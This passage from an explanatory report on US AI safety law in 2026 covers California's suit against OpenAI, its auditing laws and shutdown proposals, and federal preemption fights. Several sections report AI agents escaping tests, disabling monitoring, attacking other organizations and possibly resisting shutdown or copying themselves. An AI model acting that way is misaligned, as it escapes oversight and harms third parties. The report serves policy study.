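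These laws suit the facts better than SB 53 does. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, so the state might have had to connect OpenAI's assurances to a catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. It also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 expressly provides only for a fine. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so a claim under it might still rest on a violation of SB 53.

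The penalties could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total might be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties or the lost profits.

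The nuisance claim may be difficult to prove, because relatively few organizations are known to have been harmed and the state relies heavily on possible future harm. A judge may have to weigh the danger of OpenAI's testing against its value. Courts would have made a similar judgment about "unreasonable risk" under SB 1047, but in this case the judge would have no AI statute as a guide.

OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR. Bonta has described these as 80 known incidents, and his office has called them cyber incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the losses of control OpenAI reported are not the same as confirmed cyberattacks. The number came from his office's inquiries, and there is no public sign that it came through SB 53's reporting system.

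The state is still seeking details from OpenAI. Its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Fifteen states have also demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

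Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October admission that agents had disabled monitoring. Other companies may conclude that voluntarily disclosing incidents is legally dangerous, and publish less.

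## California's return to mandates in late 2026

Two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom began to revive parts of it. On September 9, 2026, he signed two AI auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Nine days later, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations, he ordered state agencies to study compulsory outside checks and a "kill switch" for frontier models. In November the agencies recommended both, along with some powers that were not in SB 1047. The legislature has not voted on these recommendations, so frontier developers in California still have only their duties under SB 53.

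### Two laws about auditors

SB 813 creates a process for the state to recognize independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. The signed text gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedure for suspending or removing an organization (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also bring together engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help it identify standards.

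The act explicitly does not require developers to hire any of these organizations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary. The organizations also choose whether to apply for designation. Once designated, they must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of their methods and any relevant changes to their funding, but the act does not require them to publish their findings about particular models.

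The definition of a verification organization is awkward. It must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with state law, but another clause lets it register without doing such audits. Legislators presumably wanted to admit specialists who test models but don't want to audit compliance.

AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on compliance audits, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Analyses of the 2025 drafts give some idea of the details. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) mentions a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* discusses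 stronger whistleblower protection and tighter limits on staff moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Because the duties fall on auditors and SB 53 does not require developers to have an audit, the registry will matter for frontier AI mainly if the legislature later makes audits compulsory.

Both laws respond to a complaint industry groups had made about earlier bills. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, lists several bills that lost their audit requirements before passing, including SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to mandatory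 audits was the lack of a system for deciding who may conduct them and how.

Industry groups did not welcome SB 813 either. TechNet feared that California's standards would conflict with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. BSA, a software trade group, argued that legislators should decide where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organizations that might do it. BSA also worried that the state would officially approve immature testing methods. That concern is reasonable, but California will get neither required audits nor qualified auditors if it waits for each before acting on the other.

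### How SB 813 lost its protection from liability

The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the first version of the bill was much more ambitious. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted a plan for keeping risks at an acceptable level, including those from cyberattacks, weapons and models that escaped their developers' control. It would then have certified AI models and applications that met its requirements, and withdrawn certification from those that did not.

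If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could rebut the presumption. Plaintiffs in negligence cases usually have to prove carelessness anyway, but here they would also have had to overcome the certificate. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The Attorney General would have had to prevent them from doing so through regulations on conflicts of interest and minimum requirements for the plans.

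By January 2026 McNerney had dropped the presumption and replaced this scheme with a state commission that would designate verification organizations, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The June version had a seven-member commission and two levels of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced level for systems that substantially exceeded it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field.

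The final act omits the commission and the two levels. The Government Operations Agency must decide who is competent to assess a model, but it need not decide how safe a model should be. An audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can offer a good audit as evidence of care, but the audit does not create a presumption in the developer's favor. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

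Opposition fell as the bill became narrower. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7. The Assembly later passed the final text 67 to 6, and the Senate approved it 37 to 0 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the Assembly committee's July list of supporters and opponents of SB 813. By then Anthropic was asking for a much stricter law. In 2024 it had expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted industry, government and academics to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and called for binding regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models for their risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI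 research, and the government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

At the same time, Anthropic published a more detailed proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The proposal would require developers to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review, which could include complaints about the developer's conduct during the process. The Massachusetts amendment, which Anthropic endorsed the next month, contains many of the same terms.

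OpenAI had supported the compulsory audits in Illinois and later asked California to require monitoring during development. SB 813 posed little threat to either company because neither would have to use its system.

### Newsom's September order

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on September 18, set three deadlines for the Government Operations Agency but imposed no duties on developers. The agency had until November 16, 2026, less than nine weeks, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It must finish its main tasks under SB 813 by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than the act requires, and begin carrying out AB 1405 by December 1, 2027.

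Newsom told the agency to consult national experts on whether at least four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organizations on site for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization checking regularly that it works
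- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the recent incidents

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, and attributed his change of mind to growing public alarm.

Under the second proposal, a verification organization would have decided which standards were adequate for checking a developer's documents. With several organizations competing for clients, a developer could have looked for the one with the lowest standards. The agency's November recommendations would have the state set the standards instead.

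On-site evaluators could see how a company handles models between releases, when an annual auditor would be absent. They might have helped with the escapes of 2026, several of which happened during internal tests. But they would also need technical expertise, which the federal inspectors stationed in meat plants lacked.

### What the agency recommended

The Government Operations Agency delivered its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the November 16 deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who had both worked in the White House, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich.

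The agency wants the state to set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organizations would turn these into test procedures, assess developers continuously and send unredacted findings to state regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. It also describes the baseline standards as binding on "all AI companies", whereas UA.News describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. The narrower description fits better with the agency's focus on catastrophic risk.

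Many of the recommendations have a counterpart in SB 1047, but most go further.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Duty of reasonable care, with advisory state guidance | Binding baseline standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | Annual compliance audit | Continuing model evaluation and verification, from training onward |
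| Auditors | Developer chooses, under state rules | State licenses them and might assign them |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required, with regular outside tests |
| Shutdown orders | None, though a court could issue an injunction | Officials could order an immediate shutdown, with court review afterwards |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
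| AI that develops AI | A topic for the safety framework | Disclosure of the computing used, and a state power to limit it |

The agency also wants to extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors, as SB 1047 would have done, and to former employees.

The main proposals in the governor's announcement do not include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The baseline standards might have a similar effect if a developer had to meet them before release. If the state could write precise standards, they would also be easier to apply than the "unreasonable risk" test.

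The deadline for incident reports would be 48 hours, shorter than in New York or Illinois. The wider definition of an incident would probably matter more, since most of the incidents of 2026 did not clearly qualify under SB 53.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Some outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, already test frontier models by agreement with the developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want the companies to keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can limit what evaluators see or decline to invite them back. Anthropic's June proposal would give evaluators a legal right to see certain material and wide freedom to publish, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator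 with a milder one.

SB 813 leaves this pressure in place. It lets verification organizations accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant has any operational or management dependence on a company, but the bill does not list financial dependence, which Massachusetts would prohibit. The agency must also consider whether an applicant keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment, so it could still reject an organization that earned nearly all its income from one developer.

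The new recommendations rely partly on licensing. The state could revoke the license of an organization that was no longer independent or competent, but this would be a serious threat only if officials often detected leniency. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. An honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $4 million. A lenient report would have a 5% chance of costing it a license worth $30 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million. The state would have to catch more than 13% of lenient reports to make honesty more profitable.

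The agency suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would be a more direct solution. The developer could then no longer drop an evaluator for its conclusions, and the $4 million cost of honesty would largely disappear. But the state would have few evaluators to choose from at first, and some might already have worked for the developer. Officials would also need to know which kinds of test each evaluator was good at, since cybersecurity expertise is of little use for judging a biological risk.

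Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The surcharge would raise money from companies that can afford it but would also make thorough, expensive evaluations cost slightly more.

### Switching a model off

The agency's shutdown proposal would impose a duty on developers and give the state a new power. Large developers would have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language newspaper article, developers would prepare plans with their cloud providers to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

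The developer would be responsible for acting first. The state could intervene if the developer could not or would not contain the danger and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News reports that an order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

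This reverses the order under SB 1047, where the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge before anybody stopped a model. Waiting for a hearing makes little sense if agents are already attacking a power grid. But an unnecessary shutdown could interrupt work at thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, and a later court victory would not recover the lost time. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure is therefore important, since it might often be enough to suspend one group of agents or block one dangerous use.

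How well a shutdown works depends on where the model is running. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, and a cloud provider can help it stop one on rented machines. Aldane reports in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* that Anthropic disabled access to its latest Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 on the orders of the Trump administration. The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn, but it did not involve containing a model that resisted shutdown.

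Developers cannot shut down copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. The agency acknowledged that models already on independent servers are hard to disable, Al Bayan reports. Limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, as SB 1047 did, would be fair to developers, but the state would then have no remedy against a dangerous open-weight model after its release, so only a check before release could help.

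A stolen or escaped copy raises similar problems, and the developer may not know that it exists. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own test. A kill switch is useful only after someone notices that a model needs to be stopped, so the proposals for continuous outside checks and broader incident reports may matter more than the switch itself.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

The most novel recommendations concern recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If each generation of models helped build the next, their abilities could grow faster than anyone could test them. SB 1047 touched on this only by requiring developers to consider, in a safety framework, whether a model could help someone create another dangerous one.

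The agency would require developers to disclose how much computing they use for automated AI research. The state could then limit such work if it created a material risk of catastrophe. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, said the report included a ban on recursive self-improvement. "Ban" is too strong, since the agency wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," according to AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page. The campaigners want a cap now because they fear it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

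The disclosure rule would give officials a basis for deciding when to use the power, but they would have to define automated research. An engineer who accepts suggestions from a coding assistant is still directing the work. A group of agents that proposes experiments, runs them and chooses the next ones is much closer to what worries the agency. Many projects will fall between these, and a developer facing a cap would have good reason to classify its work as directed by engineers. A cap in California alone might also lead companies to continue the research in another state with the same models.

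### Staff and money

The Government Operations Agency would need a great deal of expertise to write safety standards for frontier models, assign evaluations and decide whether an emergency justifies a shutdown. In 2025 it estimated that much simpler tasks, enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them under an earlier version of AB 1405, would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. SB 813 gave the agency more work but appropriated no money for it.

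Verification organizations could supply some of the missing knowledge, since officials would learn much more from their unredacted findings than from SB 53's summaries. But a state that relied entirely on these organizations could not tell a good evaluator from a bad one, so it would need at least a small technical staff of its own, like the Frontier Model Division in earlier drafts of SB 1047.

Timing is another difficulty. Even if the agency meets the order's May 2027 deadline, developers will have no designated organizations to use until it has considered applications. Those organizations' first annual reports to the state could not arrive before mid-2028. A law that made evaluations compulsory in early 2027 would therefore need a delayed start or temporary rules for choosing evaluators. The registry under AB 1405 might be useful outside California sooner, since Illinois's compulsory audits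 begin in January 2028.

### Reactions and the new legislature

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. He had helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, and that group had also wanted outside evaluation.

Almost all the comments in Newsroom America's article are favorable, but they come from the governor's own press releases. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also wanted immediate action. Reich, one of the four experts, complained that the sandwiches in an AI company's cafeteria get more oversight than its models.

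Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's position has changed since the campaign. In September neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not include limits on AI that develops AI.

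Newsom wanted the legislation passed before he left office. On November 23, he said that his administration had drafted it and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he expected Becerra's administration would also get it passed, but five or six months later.

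The legislative calendar makes his timetable unrealistic. The last legislative session ended on November 30, and all unfinished bills died. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, the day Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thinks a special session before then is unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

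On December 1 Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name the lawmakers, but McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. Wiener will be in Congress rather than the state legislature.

Newsom also plans to issue another executive order in the second week of December so that agencies can begin administrative work before any bill passes. Only the legislature can create the new duties and shutdown powers. Newsom now thinks Becerra is more likely than he is to call a special session, which CalMatters reports would let the new laws take effect immediately. Without one, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless legislators pass it as an urgency measure.

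## Federal preemption and campaign money

Congress or the federal courts could block any AI law that California's new legislature passes in 2027. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have put more of their effort into federal elections and into Washington, where a single act of Congress could displace all of those laws.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. The moratorium would have applied to laws on hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models, with no federal rules to replace them. No state had a frontier AI law yet, but it would probably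 have made SB 53 unenforceable from the start.

Supporters cut the moratorium to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played a key role in defeating it, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the moratorium also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Congress rejected the idea again before passing the annual defense bill that winter, according to Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

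### What an executive order can do

President Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, complains of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal agencies several tasks:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
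- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, due by March 11, 2026.
- States on the list lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies must consider similar conditions for their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what models tell people.
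- The president's advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress.

Trump's executive order does not repeal any state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, but an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot make new law. An agency can override a state only with a power that Congress has given it. States can therefore keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks them, as Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* explains. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order.

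The FTC attempted to preempt state law in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if the FTC is right, its theory would hardly affect frontier laws such as SB 53, which governs what the developer publishes. The order asked the FTC to address state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

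The Federal Communications Commission's disclosure standard would be a more direct threat to state laws, but the commission doesn't have to start work on it until Commerce publishes its list. Congress also probably never gave the commission power over AI safety plans.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But Commerce's list must include laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* counts SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the list might affect.

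A second order, from June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement for some developers to share models with the federal government before release so the government can assess security risks. Because the arrangement is voluntary, it creates no federal duty that a state law could conflict with.

### One state and the national market

Opponents of a state law can also ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional. Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The nearest example is xAI's challenge to Colorado's discrimination law, filed on April 9, 2026.

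One of xAI's arguments relied on the "dormant" Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or impose burdens on interstate trade that far outweigh the benefits to its own residents. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports xAI's complaint that the law would apply to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the company built it.

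The argument that a state AI law is unconstitutional because it affects companies in other states has become harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court ruled that effects outside California did not by themselves make the law unconstitutional.

The enacted frontier laws look fairly safe by that standard. They treat local and outside developers alike, and a company can meet most of their requirements by writing and publishing documents, without changing what it sells elsewhere. An order to shut down a model would be more open to challenge because it could interrupt service across the country. California's November recommendations therefore carry more risk under the Commerce Clause than SB 53 does.

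Disclosure laws face a different legal risk because the First Amendment limits compelled speech. xAI has also sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A loss for California would endanger SB 53, but a win would help SB 53 less, because a summary of training data is more factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

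The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on April 24, arguing that the state was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity. That argument does not apply to a law about biological weapons or stolen model weights. In *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Axios could not establish whether the intervention was part of the work on Commerce's list.

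Colorado replaced the law in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hastened this, although Governor Jared Polis had held reservations about the original since signing it in 2024.

### Trading state rules for federal ones

Only Congress can settle the matter, and its proposals have become narrower over time.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | For how long | Federal duties in return |
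|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years, later five | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of models | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | No end date | Similar, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks and emergency orders |
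| Revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws that protect people less than the federal act | Full text not released | Adds disclosure and audits for AI that helps build AI |

In March 2026, the White House published a legislative blueprint that asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws. House Republican leaders endorsed it, but a bill would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

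Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to win those votes by offering federal safety rules. Their 269-page June draft borrowed heavily from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Two trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, rejected any preemption of state authority over AI development. Ted Lieu, who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, was among the Democrats who said the draft could not serve as a basis for talks.

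Trahan and Obernolte then split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) is in several ways stricter than any state law in force or about to take effect. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. A licensed verification organization would judge whether the largest companies' precautions were adequate, meaning that each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

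The bill also covers some companies that spend heavily on AI but are exempt under the states' $500 million revenue test. It applies to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion would need a safety framework and an annual audit.

In return, states could no longer "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas listed in the table. The word "new" might spare duties that already existed when the act passed. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

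Read literally, the clause would apparently still let states legislate on whistleblower protection, shutdown capability and bans on dangerous releases, because these are not among the three areas. A state would lose its disclosure rules but could still impose the mandates that developers have fought hardest. The July text does not clearly block such mandates, though a court might if they interfered with the federal system. The June draft would have displaced most of these mandates along with the disclosure rules, because they regulate how companies develop models.

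According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI thought the July bill was much better than the draft because of its narrower preemption and strong audits. The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of the bills from the package had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

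After the November elections, Trahan released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal act but not weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. Somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective, which could be difficult for a law that required faster incident reports but weaker audits.

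### How much of a patchwork there is

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that a patchwork of state rules would put the country behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The figures behind this argument mostly concern AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,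 which has little to do with frontier safety laws, since a hospital or shop that starts using AI has no duties under SB 53.

Only three states have frontier laws, and those laws largely match. A large developer can write one safety framework covering the ten topics the laws share and use much the same transparency report in all three states. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it meets each state's ordinary deadline. It must also register in New York and Illinois and hire an auditor for Illinois. These costs are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The most expensive duties don't apply to start-ups, which according to the executive order suffer most from the patchwork of state laws.

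The argument against a patchwork of state laws will become stronger if the pending proposals pass. Massachusetts could require an evaluation every 120 days while California set its own baseline standards and sent in licensed verifiers. A company could probably comply with both by following the stricter rule on each point, but its safety staff would have to answer questions about the same model from several groups of outsiders. Two states might also disagree about whether an emergency justified a shutdown, and the more cautious state would in effect decide for the whole country.

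Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has not passed any frontier safety rules, so displacing state law first would leave a gap. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said state legislators had been a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress had stalled. This is a good argument against a moratorium that sets no federal rules, but a weaker one against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state rules with stricter ones. Congress could still repeal the federal duties later, or an administration could decline to enforce them. The July bill partly guards against weak enforcement by letting state attorneys general sue for violations of the federal act.

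Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

### Copying as a defense

A legislature can partly protect its law from federal preemption by copying another state's, because companies spend less to comply with similar laws and have less reason to ask Congress for relief. New York adopted most of California's text a few months after the executive order, and Illinois copied much of it too. California and Illinois also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules.

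It is hard to tell how far the threat of federal preemption caused this. Hochul reportedly wanted California's wording anyway, and OpenAI was asking states for matching laws. The threat also didn't stop states from proposing or adopting stricter measures. Illinois added mandatory audits after the order, the Massachusetts Senate voted for model evaluations while the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, and California's agencies recommended shutdown powers. The threat seems to have affected the wording of state laws more than how strict they are.

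When states copy each other's laws, they also copy the mistakes. New York and Illinois adopted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident with few changes. Companies can also cite uniformity as a reason to oppose a stricter bill, as OpenAI did in Massachusetts. The three states' similar statutes also gave Trahan and Obernolte a model for a federal law that would displace all three.

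### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the network as borrowing the cryptocurrency industry's model of collecting a very large fund, punishing a few opponents and helping friends in both parties.

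Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. Pledges and money raised by affiliates may explain the difference, and one affiliate is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The largest known donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the New York Times.

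The network wants a national framework in place of separate state laws. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it backed Obernolte in his primary and called its chosen candidates "proven legislative champions". Obernolte later introduced a bill with stricter safety duties than the state laws, so the network's candidates do not necessarily oppose regulation and may care more about whether it is federal or state.

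On the other side, Public First supports candidates who favor stricter rules. Carson, the critic of the June draft, co-founded it. One of its committees had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). So the money on both sides came largely from people who build or finance AI.

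### Bores, Wiener and the midterms

Leading the Future made Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, its first major target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Because Public First outspent Leading the Future, his defeat does not show that industry spending decided the race.

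If the campaign was also meant to deter state legislators, it had little visible effect. Within three months of Bores's defeat, Pritzker had signed SB 315, the Massachusetts Senate had voted for evaluations, and California had enacted two laws on AI auditing.

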